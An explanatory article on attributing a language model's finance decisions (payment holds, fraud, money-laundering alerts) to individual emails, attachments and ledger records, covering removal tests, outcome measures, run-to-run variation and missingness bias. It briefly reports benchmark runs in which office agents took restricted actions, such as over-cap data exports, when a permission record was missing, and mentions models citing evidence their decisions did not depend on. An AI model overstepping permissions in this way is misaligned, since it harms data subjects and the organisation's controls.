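# Attributing a model's decision to individual inputs when it combines emails, attachments and transaction records

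## How a model reaches a decision from emails, attachments and transaction records

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. Companies have begun to give such models office decisions that a clerk would make from a folder of mixed papers: whether to pay an invoice, whether a card transaction looks fraudulent, whether an insurance claim is in order. The folder might hold an email thread, a PDF attachment and some rows from a payments database, and out of all that comes one short answer. Input attribution is the attempt to work out what each item contributed to the answer. An *input* here is one unit whose contribution is in question, which could be an email, an attachment or a set of transaction rows. (Many papers say "source" for the same thing.)

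The model rarely reads the original emails, attachments and transaction records. Other software first fetches, converts, shortens and combines them, and the model reads the result. Differences between this result and the originals can determine the decision before the model generates any output.

Systems that combine inputs like these exist. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists several accounts-payable agents, including one that extracts data from PDF or image invoices and another that checks the data against purchase orders, contracts and business rules. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that investigates credit-card fraud alerts by querying a transaction database, charting the results and writing a report. *FINCH* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for finance and accounting, draws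 mainly on real spreadsheets and emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It is especially useful here because its makers recorded what they did to each file before a model received it.

### From the records to the context

A program first has to collect the records. A mail connector pulls a thread and a query pulls rows from the ledger, and the model receives only what they retrieve. In a payables task from *AutoDataBench* (2026), the model must combine a control spreadsheet with a collections policy emailed the month before and with vendor threads, some of which change what a vendor owes. If the connector misses a thread that changes an amount, the model will get a sum wrong, and nothing in the spreadsheet will reveal the error. Real mailboxes often have such gaps. *FINCH* searched the Enron emails for threads that contained both the starting file and the finished one,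 and found relatively few. In others, the email stated a clear goal but included only some of the files.

Next, software converts every file into a form the model can take in, either tokens (short pieces of text) or, in some cases, images. In the *FINCH* tests, the same PDF could reach different models in three forms. GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro received the file itself. Grok 4 received text that a software library had extracted from it. Qwen 3 Max, which could not take images, received a written description without the layout. Comparing those models on a PDF invoice therefore partly means comparing three different inputs.

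Spreadsheets can also lose information when they are converted to text. An earlier framework wrote them out as plain text tables, without cell addresses, data types or formulas. *FINCH* restores all three by writing each cell as an address, a value, a type and a formula. In one of its examples, the heading of a column in a pricing sheet suggests a daily exposure figure, but the formula in the cells shows that the column encodes a 55-day payment timing. A conversion that keeps only the displayed values loses the evidence for the correct reading.

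The system then has to select material, because there is usually far too much. The fraud assistant that Shuster and colleagues built, for example, selects several times. Its agents are models that each carry out part of the task, in some cases with tools. One agent plans a line of inquiry, such as whether distant purchases are normal for this cardholder. A second writes code that pulls the past week's transactions and plots them on a map. A third describes the clusters on the map. When the planning agent finds no further direction worth pursuing, a fourth writes up the findings so far and then extracts the evidence it rates as most important. A last agent reads that report and classifies the transaction as fraudulent or legitimate. The agent that gives the verdict therefore works from a summary of selected findings, some of which are descriptions of maps of selected transactions. Each agent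 also has its own context, so anyone explaining the decision must first settle which agent's answer to explain.

Selection also goes wrong fairly often. When the *FINCH* team went through the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they put 25% of them down to data retrieval, such as taking values from the wrong sheet, table or range of rows. (They stopped at the first clear error in each failed workflow, so the figure leaves out later mistakes.)

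The last step before the model answers is to assemble its *context*, which is all the text and images it receives. The context has a maximum size. For the models that *FINCH* tested through programming interfaces, the limit ranged from 256,000 tokens to about 1.05 million. The largest workflow covers 3.7 million cells, so it would not fit even at one token per cell. The software reserved 32,000 tokens for the reply, cut the excess from the end of the spreadsheet data and added a notice that data was missing. In a ledger that runs from oldest to newest, a cut at the end removes the latest payments, and without a notice the model would have no sign that they existed.

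An *available input* exists in the organisation's records, whether or not the model received it. A *delivered input* was in the model's context, in the form in which the model received it. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which an accounts-payable agent handles a $45,000 invoice using a written procedure that treats anything under $50,000 as standard. Current policy requires a procurement review above $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure, so that rule was available but not delivered. A database query did deliver a field that marked the vendor for procurement review, but the agent ignored it. A delivered input can therefore influence a decision, but it doesn't always do so.

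A missing record can also make a system more likely to take the riskier action. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave office agents tasks that depended on a permission in the company's records. Across six models and 27 matched tasks, the agents took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that the permission was absent, and in 10.3% when the deciding record was missing. In the worst task, a rule capped data exports at 100,000 people. With the running total for January to September removed and October's increment of 8,000 left in place, the agents exported the data in 26 of 36 runs. The effect was concentrated in four privacy tasks, which accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions in the missing-record runs. In the other 23 tasks, the agents took the restricted action in 4.7% of runs with the record missing and 2.9% with it present, a difference small enough to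 be chance.

### From the context to the answer

The model's reply comes out one token at a time. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. In the notation of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, with C for the supplied material, Q for the question and r₁, r₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply R:

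p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

If a reply has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the whole reply has probability 0.72. The same context can produce different answers on different runs because the software draws tokens at random. A single "yes" or "no" is therefore a poor thing to explain, since another run with the same inputs could have given the opposite answer.

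To attribute a decision, an investigator changes the inputs and tracks the effect on a number called the *outcome measure*. For a decision with two possible answers, the natural choice is the probability that the model gives one of them. If a provider does not reveal probabilities, the investigator can run the model many times and count how often it gives that answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues track the probability of the exact reply that the model gave, or of one chosen sentence in it, which suits longer texts. The choice of measure affects the finding, because an input might greatly change the wording of a reply without changing the decision.

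### An invented payment case

This example and its numbers are invented. A model must answer "hold" or "release" for a payment to a supplier. The question names the supplier and the sum but not the bank account. There are three inputs. Email E, which appears to come from the supplier, gives a new account number. PDF invoice A gives the same new number. Payment history T, a set of ledger rows, shows that earlier payments went to the old number. The supplier may really have changed banks, or somebody may be trying to divert the money.

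The outcome measure is the probability of "hold". Three inputs allow eight combinations:

| Inputs delivered | Account numbers in the context | Probability of "hold" |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.10 |
| E | new | 0.10 |
| A | new | 0.10 |
| T | old | 0.10 |
| E and A | new, twice | 0.10 |
| E and T | new and old | 0.90 |
| A and T | new and old | 0.90 |
| E, A and T | new, twice, and old | 0.90 |

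The model leans strongly towards "hold" when it has both the old number and the new one, and towards "release" otherwise. T has no effect alone, and E and A together have no effect without T. When T is present, adding either E or A is enough to shift the model towards "hold", and adding the other changes nothing. A real model's probabilities would vary a little from row to row, and would change with the order of the documents and the wording of the question. The simplified numbers here make it possible to check any attribution method's results by hand.

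The table also shows why delivery matters. Suppose all three inputs are available, but the ledger query covers only the last 30 days and the company pays this supplier once a quarter, so the query returns no rows. The model works from the fifth row of the table, with E and A alone, and most likely answers "release". A manager who later opens the folder and finds the old account number will think the model overlooked an obvious mismatch, but the model never had both numbers to compare. If the conversion step had lost the invoice text instead, the model would have worked from E and T, the probability would have stayed at 0.90, and nobody would have noticed the fault.

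### What caused the answer and what supports it

Suppose now that the model answers "hold" and somebody asks which documents the answer rests on. The question has two meanings, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separated and named. *Corroborative attribution* names the inputs that support the answer, whether or not they caused it. *Contributive attribution* names the inputs that caused it. The paper puts both into one form: an evaluator scores each pair of a source and a piece of the output, and the pairs that reach a cutoff count as attributions. The type depends on the evaluator. A corroborative one can ask whether the source implies the statement, which takes only the two texts. A contributive one has to ask about the behaviour of a particular model. (For contributive attribution Worledge and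 colleagues mostly had training data in mind; Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the documents in the context.)

In the payment case, an input can corroborate the model's decision without having caused it. Suppose the model received only E and T and answered "hold". Invoice A, still in the records, shows the same new account number as E. It would be correct to cite A as corroboration but false to cite it as a cause, because A was not in the context. When the model receives all three inputs, each corroborates the mismatch, but the causes are harder to state. Removing T lowers the probability of "hold" to 0.10, while removing E alone or A alone changes nothing. Running the model again without an input (a removal test) can establish these effects, but reading the documents cannot.

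A passage can also contribute to a statement without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a fact in its context and states something untrue. A corroborative search may find nothing, because no document supports the statement, but a contributive method would identify the passage that the model misread, which is useful to somebody trying to repair the system.

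The kind of attribution needed depends on who is asking. A reviewer in the accounts department has a few minutes to decide whether to ring the supplier, and mostly needs supporting evidence, such as which two numbers disagree and in which documents. An auditor who arrives months later, perhaps after money has gone to the wrong account, needs to know which inputs caused the decision. That takes a stored copy of the inputs as the model received them, since the mailbox and the ledger will have changed by then. The supplier waiting for the money also has an interest, and if they are a sole trader, European Union data protection law can give them a right to an explanation when a significant decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the person concerned may require an explanation of the procedure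 and principles actually applied, in a form that lets them understand which of their personal data the automated decision used. The Court held that a complex formula such as an algorithm does not meet that requirement by itself, but that for credit profiling like that in the case, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result.

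### What current evaluations measure

Published tests of mixed-input systems mostly measure whether the answer was right and show much less about which input produced it. *FINCH* gives each workflow a pass or a fail as a whole. Among the systems that human evaluators scored, GPT 5.1 Pro did best, passing 38.4% of workflows, though newer models have since replaced this late-2025 one. *AutoDataBench* scores an agent by the state in which it leaves the company's software. An invoice-review task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) also gives a fifth of the score to the quality of the stated reason, based on whether it names the correct discrepancy, with amounts and line references that a reviewer can act on. A good stated reason is supporting evidence of what drove the decision, but it doesn't settle the question. A model could flag an invoice because of the tone of an email, then find a genuine discrepancy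 to write down and still get full marks.

Shuster and colleagues come closer to measuring influence. They report that a language model judge rated 72% of the evidence in their assistant's investigations as having a high or very high impact on how suspicious the transaction looked. But rating how much a finding should matter is different from rerunning the assistant without it to see whether the decision changes.

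The best evidence about causes comes from Zhao and Lin, who kept the request fixed and changed only the authorisation fact in the records and whatever depended on it. Agents completed 89.5% of the tasks when the records permitted the action, and did something prohibited in 3.8% of runs when the records forbade it. Rewriting irrelevant details, such as names and record order, changed the average success rate by about one percentage point. Outcomes in these tasks clearly depend on the authorisation fact, but these results are averages over many runs and don't show what decided any one payment.

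Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, coded 49 sources from the wider literature, 18 of them on fraud and investigation. He finds that papers claiming a model's rationale supports its decision report generated explanations and comparisons with attribution scores, but still need to show that the rationale is faithful and agrees with the sources. He calls this one of the weakest areas of evidence in the collection. No second coder checked his judgments, and he acknowledges that the survey covers traditional bank fraud thinly.

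A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.90 turn out as predicted. None of the 18 fraud sources reports evidence of calibration. The 0.90 in the payment case therefore describes how strongly the model favours "hold". An investigator can track how this number changes, but would need a separate study of past payments to learn how often a hold at 0.90 is the right decision.

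## Removing one input and running the model again

To find out whether an answer depended on an input, an investigator can remove the input and run the model again. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) treats such reruns as the reference standard for judging whether a model accurately reports what it relied on. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure and in telling a real change from chance.

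### The procedure

The investigator starts from a stored copy of the context, in the form in which the model received it, and works through five steps:

1. Fix the model version, its settings, the instructions and the question.
2. Run the model on the full context and record the outcome measure.
3. Delete one input from the copy and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the model again and record the outcome measure.
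5. Subtract the second figure from the first, restore the input, and repeat with the next one.

The difference in step 5 is the *leave-one-out effect* of that input.

Step 2 may look unnecessary, since the model has already given its decision. But that was a single reply, and the investigator needs to know how often the model gives it. The model version matters because a provider can replace the model behind a product name, and a comparison between last month's answer and today's rerun would then mix the effect of the input with the effect of the update. The deletion also has to happen in the stored copy. If somebody deletes an email from the mailbox and lets the whole system run again, the search may fetch a different email in its place. (Step 3 leaves open what, if anything, should fill the gap, and that choice can change the result.)

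### The leave-one-out formula

When the outcome measure is the probability of the model's original reply, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the effect of an input s as:

effect of s = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

As before, R is the model's original reply, Q is the question, C is the full context, and p(R | Q, C) is the probability of that exact reply. "C without s" is the full context with input s deleted. The logarithm is natural.

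In this version of the test, the software appends the original reply to the shortened context and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that reply, rather than having the model write a new one. With n inputs this takes n + 1 runs, one with everything present and one for each deletion. A folder of three documents needs only four runs, but a context split into thousands of sentences can take far more computation than the original reply did, so researchers have developed faster approximations.

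We use logarithms because the product of the token probabilities becomes tiny for a long reply. With 200 tokens at 0.9 each, it is less than one in a billion. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and the difference between two logs is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. An effect of 0 means the deletion did not change the reply's probability, and an effect of 0.69 means the reply was twice as probable with the input as without it. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used that factor of two as the cutoff for calling a source relevant. In the payment case, if the whole reply is the single token "hold", deleting the payment history T gives an effect of log 0.90 − log 0.10 = 2.20, a ratio of nine to one.

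The effect can also be negative. Suppose the folder held a fourth document, a note of a phone call in which the supplier confirmed the new account. Deleting it would probably make "hold" more likely, so its effect on "hold" would be negative. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) counts a change in either direction as influence, while a method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero. For a payment decision it is better to keep the sign, because an auditor will want to know which documents made paying more likely.

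### Which number to track

The same subtraction works with other measures. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for any fixed rule that turns a context into a single number, such as the log-probability of a given reply. For a decision, the main candidates are the log-probability of the original text, the probability of the decision, and whether the decision flips. These measures can give conflicting results for the same deletion.

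Suppose that the model, given all three inputs, replies: "Hold. The account number in the email and on the invoice differs from the one used for earlier payments." If we delete invoice A, the model still has the email and the payment history, so the probability of "hold" stays at 0.90. But the words "and on the invoice" become very unlikely, because the context no longer contains an invoice. If their probability fell from 0.60 to 0.001, that phrase alone would lower the reply's log-probability by 6.4. The invoice would then look very important when measured by the log-probability of the text, even though deleting it doesn't change the decision. Both results are correct, because the invoice affected what the model wrote about the payment but, with the email still there, didn't affect whether the model held it.

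The length of the explanation causes a related problem. If a deletion lowers the probability of each of 200 tokens from 0.95 to 0.90, the text reads much as before, but the total effect is 10.8, about five times the effect of T on the token "hold". Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, avoid this by averaging over the tokens, which reduces the 10.8 to 0.054. But averaging can hide a large effect on the decision. If "hold" is the only token in a 201-token reply whose probability changes, the 2.20 shrinks to about 0.01. So when the question is about the decision, measuring the decision alone is safest.

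The measure that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for a chosen part of a reply can do that, if the chosen part is the decision. It holds fixed everything the model wrote before that part. This works well if the reply opens with the decision, but if a page of reasoning comes first, that page stays in place when an input is removed. The investigator deletes T, but the retained reasoning still mentions that earlier payments went to a different account, so the model still tends to choose "hold" and T appears not to matter. To avoid this, the investigator has to let the model generate new reasoning in every run and then look only at the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues more broadly that a single chain of reasoning is inadequate for claims about causes, because a reasoning model could have written many different ones. The paper therefore regenerates the text many times and compares the resulting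 distributions.

The third measure, the flip, is the easiest to explain to a manager. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, built a tool that searches for deletions that change a model's answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and stray spaces. But a flip is a coarse measure. If the decision is whichever of two answers is more probable, a fall in the chosen answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the decision, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 does not. Comparing only one run before the deletion with one run after it is even less reliable. When the probability of "hold" is 0.90, two runs on identical inputs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so an investigator who deletes an irrelevant document and reruns the model once has the same 18% chance of seeing a flip that the deletion didn't cause.

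Some studies also require the answer to agree with the input. In the work by Zhou and colleagues, each piece of information points to a particular answer and counts as influential only if the model gives that answer when the information is present and rarely gives it otherwise. Email E in effect asks the company to pay, so it is not influential under this definition, even though deleting it lowers "hold" from 0.90 to 0.10 when the model receives only E and T. The definition suits their purpose of studying whether models adopt what they read, but in a fraud review it would leave out the most suspicious document in the folder.

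When an interface returns only text, the probabilities are unavailable. For this case, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score how similar the new reply is to the original, and found that some of these scores gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities. They tested this on summaries, where similarity of meaning is roughly what matters. Similarity is likely to be a poor guide for a two-way decision, because "hold this payment" and "release this payment" differ by one word. Counting the decisions over repeated runs is simpler.

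### Why identical runs differ

Most of the variation between runs comes from the random draw of tokens. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one, which removes this randomness, but not every model allows this setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that *GPT-5* does not let users set the temperature, and *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, reports that some reasoning models do not accept 0.

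Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large open model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell the researchers about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was only in wording.

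The cause was rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix made the model slower, and a separate test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that runs its own model can choose to accept the slower speed, but a customer of somebody else's service usually can't make that choice.

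Rounding also affects the probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four fairly small models repeatedly and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 moved much less. An investigator who can read the probabilities should therefore repeat the full-context run a few times and disregard any leave-one-out effect no larger than the spread among those repeats. Models that reason at length need more care. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a tiny difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of reasoning and a different answer.

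Temperature 0 would be a bad choice for measuring a decision even if it were perfectly repeatable. If a deletion lowers the probability of "hold" from 0.90 to 0.55, "hold" remains the top token, so every run at temperature 0 gives the same answer as before and hides a large effect. It is better to run the model many times at the temperature the system used for the real decision.

### How many runs are enough

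With repeated runs, the investigator estimates each probability by the share of runs that end in "hold". Shares from small samples bounce around, and the usual measure of how much is the standard error. For the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, it is:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Suppose deleting a document lowers the estimated probability of "hold" from 0.90 to 0.80. A rough 95% interval for the true fall extends about two standard errors either side of the observed 0.10.

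| Runs per condition | Standard error | Rough 95% interval for the fall of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.12 to 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

With 20 runs per condition, a fall from 18 holds to 16 could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs per condition, the equivalent fall from 90 to 80 is barely significant at the 95% level, and an investigator would miss a true fall of this size about half the time. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. If the investigator tests many documents at the 95% level, about one in twenty of those with no effect will appear to have one.

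The formula is also unreliable for small samples. If all 20 runs end in "hold", it gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never answer anything else. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals calculated this way are usually too narrow when data are scarce. For a single share, they recommend the Wilson interval (a standard correction) or a Bayesian interval. For 20 holds out of 20, both intervals have a lower end of about 0.84. For a difference between two small samples, they recommend the Bayesian method.

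Large effects need far fewer runs. Deleting T lowers "hold" from 0.90 to 0.10, a drop of more than eight standard errors even with 20 runs per condition. Zhou and colleagues used four reruns for each piece of information and set aside the unclear cases. A single rerun reproduced their labels with about 97% accuracy, averaged over influential and non-influential cases, though they call this figure optimistic because the single rerun was one of the four.

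### Removing and keeping inputs in the payment case

An input is *necessary* if the model would not have given the answer without it, and *sufficient* if the model gives the answer with that input alone. Since the model gives probabilities, both terms need a cutoff, and this section uses 0.50. Deleting one input from the full context tests whether it is necessary, and deleting all the others tests whether it is sufficient.

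| Input | "Hold" with this input removed | Fall from 0.90 | "Hold" with this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email E | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Invoice A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Payment history T | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The transaction history (T) is necessary but not sufficient for the decision to hold. The last column shows that with T alone, the probability of "hold" is 0.10, the same as with no inputs, because the old account number matters only when there is a new one to compare it with. Somebody who saw only the middle columns could conclude that the history decided it. A manager who believed that might look for something odd in the supplier's past payments, when the sensible step is to ring the supplier about the new account. E and A are neither necessary nor sufficient, but their zeros do not make them irrelevant, since each can stand in for the other.

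The tool that Rorseth and colleagues built searches in two ways. One search deletes groups of documents from the full context until the answer changes. The other starts from an empty context and adds documents until the model gives the answer in question. In one of their examples, the user asks how many times Novak Djokovic won a player-of-the-year award between 2010 and 2019, and each document names one year's winner. The model answers five, and the tool cites the five documents that together produce this answer, one for each year he won. No single document could be expected to produce it alone.

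### What one removal establishes

If the fall is too large to be due to chance, a removal test shows that this model's answer in this case depended on the input. The test doesn't show whether "hold" was correct, because the result for T would be the same whether the supplier was a victim of fraud or had simply changed banks.

Removing an input also doesn't show how the model used it. T contains dates and amounts as well as the old account number, and the deletion removed them all. The model may have compared the two account numbers, or something else in the ledger may have made it cautious. Changing only the account number in T would help to separate these explanations. A score of zero is just as hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues point out that their test measures whether the answer depends on an input, not whether the model relied on it internally, so information that reinforces an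 answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removal scores identify where a model's claims came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. According to the paper, this is because a model can often produce the same value from another document or from memory, so the removal score stays small whichever source the claim came from.

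The result may not apply even to a slightly different folder. Deleting E has no effect when all three inputs are present, but it would have lowered "hold" from 0.90 to 0.10 if the invoice had never arrived. The order of the inputs can also matter. In another example from Rorseth and colleagues, moving one document from first place to second changed the model's choice of best tennis player from Roger Federer to Djokovic. An auditor would have to repeat the test on many payments to learn how the model treats changed bank details in general.

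## What replaces a removed input and what is held fixed

"Without the invoice" can describe several situations. The supplier might never have sent one, the file might have failed to open, or the invoice might have arrived with the usual account number on it. A removal test puts the model in one of these situations, and the invoice's measured effect depends on which one the investigator picks.

### Four ways to take an input away

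With silent deletion, the investigator removes the document from the stored context and leaves no sign that it was there. This estimates what the model would have answered if the document had never existed. Replacing the document with a notice such as "file could not be opened" instead tests how the model behaves when it has a sign that a document is missing. A substitute is a real but harmless document of the same kind, such as the supplier's previous invoice, which keeps the folder's length and form roughly unchanged. With a field edit, the investigator keeps the document and changes one fact in it, for example by restoring the old account number.

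The table applies all four to email E and invoice A in the payment case and leaves payment history T in place. These figures are also invented.

| What happens to E and A | Probability of "hold" | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion of both | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "File could not be opened" in place of each | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| An earlier email and invoice, both with the old number | 0.10 | 0.80 |
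| Both kept, with the new number changed to the old one | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With the notices, "hold" falls only to 0.55, because the model treats two unreadable files as a reason for caution. The joint effect of E and A is therefore 0.80 with silent deletion and 0.35 with notices. The difference of 0.45 is the effect of the notices themselves, which raise "hold" from 0.10 with T alone to 0.55. An auditor who wants to know what the two documents contributed should use silent deletion. An accounts department that wants to know what the model will do when the attachment reader breaks down should use the result with notices.

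The other three methods agree here only because this invented model reacts to so little. Substitutes in particular can add information. Suppose the model had received only E and A, so that "hold" stood at 0.10. Replacing A with the previous invoice adds the old account number to a folder where E gives the new one, and this mismatch raises "hold" to 0.90. Somebody who read this as the effect of removing A would wrongly conclude that A had made the model more likely to release the payment. Harmless substitutes are hard to find in a fraud review because almost any real invoice from the supplier contains an account number.

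Field edits are more precise and can show which part of T mattered. If the investigator changes only the account number in T to match the new one and "hold" still falls to 0.10, the number explains the effect. If "hold" stays near 0.90, the model is reacting to something else in the ledger. But the investigator has to guess in advance which field to test.

Deleting a record can also affect a real model differently from editing it. The office agents that Zhao and Lin tested took the restricted action about three times as often when the deciding record was missing as when it showed that the permission was absent.

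### Traces of the removed input

Documents in a folder refer to one another, so even a silent deletion usually leaves traces. If the investigator deletes the invoice, the email still says "see attached". If they delete an email, a later reply may quote it in full, and the model still has the new account number. Deleting a ledger row can leave a running balance that no longer adds up.

These traces distort the result in different ways. The quoted reply hides the removed email's effect, because the email's contents are still in the reply. A broken balance can create an effect if the model holds the payment because the arithmetic looks wrong. The words "see attached" with nothing attached could act much like a notice, and might make the model more cautious or make no difference.

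The investigator can clean up the traces of a removed input, but each correction changes the context further. Deleting an email and every quotation of it measures the effect of the information, while deleting only the original message measures the effect of that one copy. Either measurement can be sensible, as long as the investigator records which one it was. Correcting a ledger takes more work. After removing a payment of 4,000, the investigator has to raise every later balance by 4,000 or lower the opening balance by the same amount, and the new figures may then disagree with a bank statement elsewhere in the folder.

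Edits can also leave contradictions. An email that announces "our new bank details" but gives the old account number is strange in itself, so an edit that changes the number has to change the announcement too.

### Missingness bias

*Missingness bias* is the distortion that occurs when a model reacts to the gap or filler left by a removed input. The term comes from research on images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and recorded how a standard image classifier labelled them. As they blacked out more patches, the labels drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The classifier seemed to be labelling the pattern of black squares. Its labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant parts of each picture first.

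They compared this with a vision transformer, a model that splits an image into patches and processes each as a token. They could then leave out a patch's tokens instead of painting the patch black, and the drift towards odd classes disappeared. They also ran LIME, a method that scores parts of an input by switching them on and off, with eight filler colours. For the standard classifier, the parts LIME ranked highest changed so much with the colour that the explanations were almost as inconsistent as random ones.

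Jain and colleagues remark that removing words from a sentence is easy by comparison. Later tests on text suggest that it isn't so simple. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias as a shift in the mix of answers that a model gives. Written out, the formula is:

missingness bias = sum over all classes c of q(c) × log( q(c) / p(c) )

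Let p(c) be the share of original inputs that the model puts in class c, and q(c) the share after random removals. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. Suppose a model answers "hold" for 20% of ordinary payments, but for 50% after notices replace a random half of the documents. The bias is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22.

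The formula counts every shift as bias, including shifts a good model should show. In the payment case, deleting T removes the mismatch between the account numbers, so random deletions would lower the share of holds even for a model that ignored gaps. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing two fillers on the same removals. If silently deleting the same documents lowered the share of holds from 20% to 10%, the measure would be about 0.04. The model lost the same evidence both times, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.22 comes from the notices. The formula can also miss a problem completely, because changes in opposite directions on different payments cancel out.

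Sridhar and colleagues tested eight medical datasets made up of images, exam questions and tables. For the exam questions, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, and replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The bias was 0.16 on one set of questions and 0.19 on another. Deleting the words instead made little difference on the first set (0.15) but increased the bias on the second (0.26). Deletion can therefore bias results for text too, at least when it leaves broken sentences. Deleting a whole email may cause less bias because the other documents stay readable, but the study did not test this.

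Blank cells in a table also introduce bias. With XGBoost, a widely used program that makes predictions from many small decision trees, filling missing values with the column average gave a bias between 0.10 and 0.12 on all three tables. Letting XGBoost handle the blanks itself more than doubled the bias on two of them.

### Correcting the model's scores

The remedy that Sridhar and colleagues propose, called MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it produces a raw score for each possible answer. MCal takes the list of scores z and replaces it with:

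corrected scores = Wz + b

For m possible answers, W is a grid of m × m numbers and b is a list of m numbers. The researchers collected pairs of inputs, one original and one with parts removed. They chose W and b so that the corrected answer on the input with parts removed matched the model's answer on the original as often as possible. They found that fitting a separate correction for each removal rate, such as 10% or 20% of the words, works better.

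The adjustment reduced the bias to below 0.001 on one set of exam questions and to 0.009 on the other. On one of the medical tables, it reduced the bias from 0.10 to 0.00002. The researchers call much of the bias superficial because such a simple adjustment would not have worked if the removals had disrupted the model's processing in a complicated way.

MCal needs the model's raw scores, which companies that rent a model through an interface often cannot get. It can also overfit when there are many possible answers. A further concern for payment decisions is that MCal trains its correction to recover the original answer after a removal, whereas a removal test is meant to find cases in which the answer should change. A correction this simple probably can't reconstruct what one particular invoice contributed, but it could push the scores towards the usual answer and so hide part of a real effect.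 The evidence that MCal improves explanations comes mainly from brain scans. For text, Sridhar and colleagues show selected exam questions in which medically relevant words gained importance, and they say experts still need to check this.

An investigator with three documents and no raw scores can run a simpler control by replacing a document that shouldn't matter, such as a delivery note, with the same notice. If the model then chooses "hold" more often, the notice is the cause. It also helps to repeat an important test with a second kind of replacement and report both results.

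### Changing facts in money-laundering alerts

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) combines edits with removals in a system that sorts money-laundering alerts into "dismiss", "monitor" and "escalate". For each alert, the model receives labelled blocks of evidence, including policy guidance, the customer's profile, the rule that triggered the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. The model must cite these blocks by label and list contradicting or missing evidence separately.

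The system then tests the explanation. Some tests change the facts, for example by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty or narrowing the time window, to find the smallest change that flips the decision. Rules exclude impossible edits such as negative amounts. Other tests remove or replace a piece of evidence that the model cited and run the model again. These are meant to catch what the paper calls "decorative citations", which are references to evidence the decision did not depend on.

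To pass the removal test, the model must stop citing the missing evidence and change its decision or its reasons in the expected direction. The full system scored 0.76 on this measure, which the paper calls counterfactual faithfulness. The same system without the checks scored 0.57, and a language model without retrieved evidence scored 0.39.

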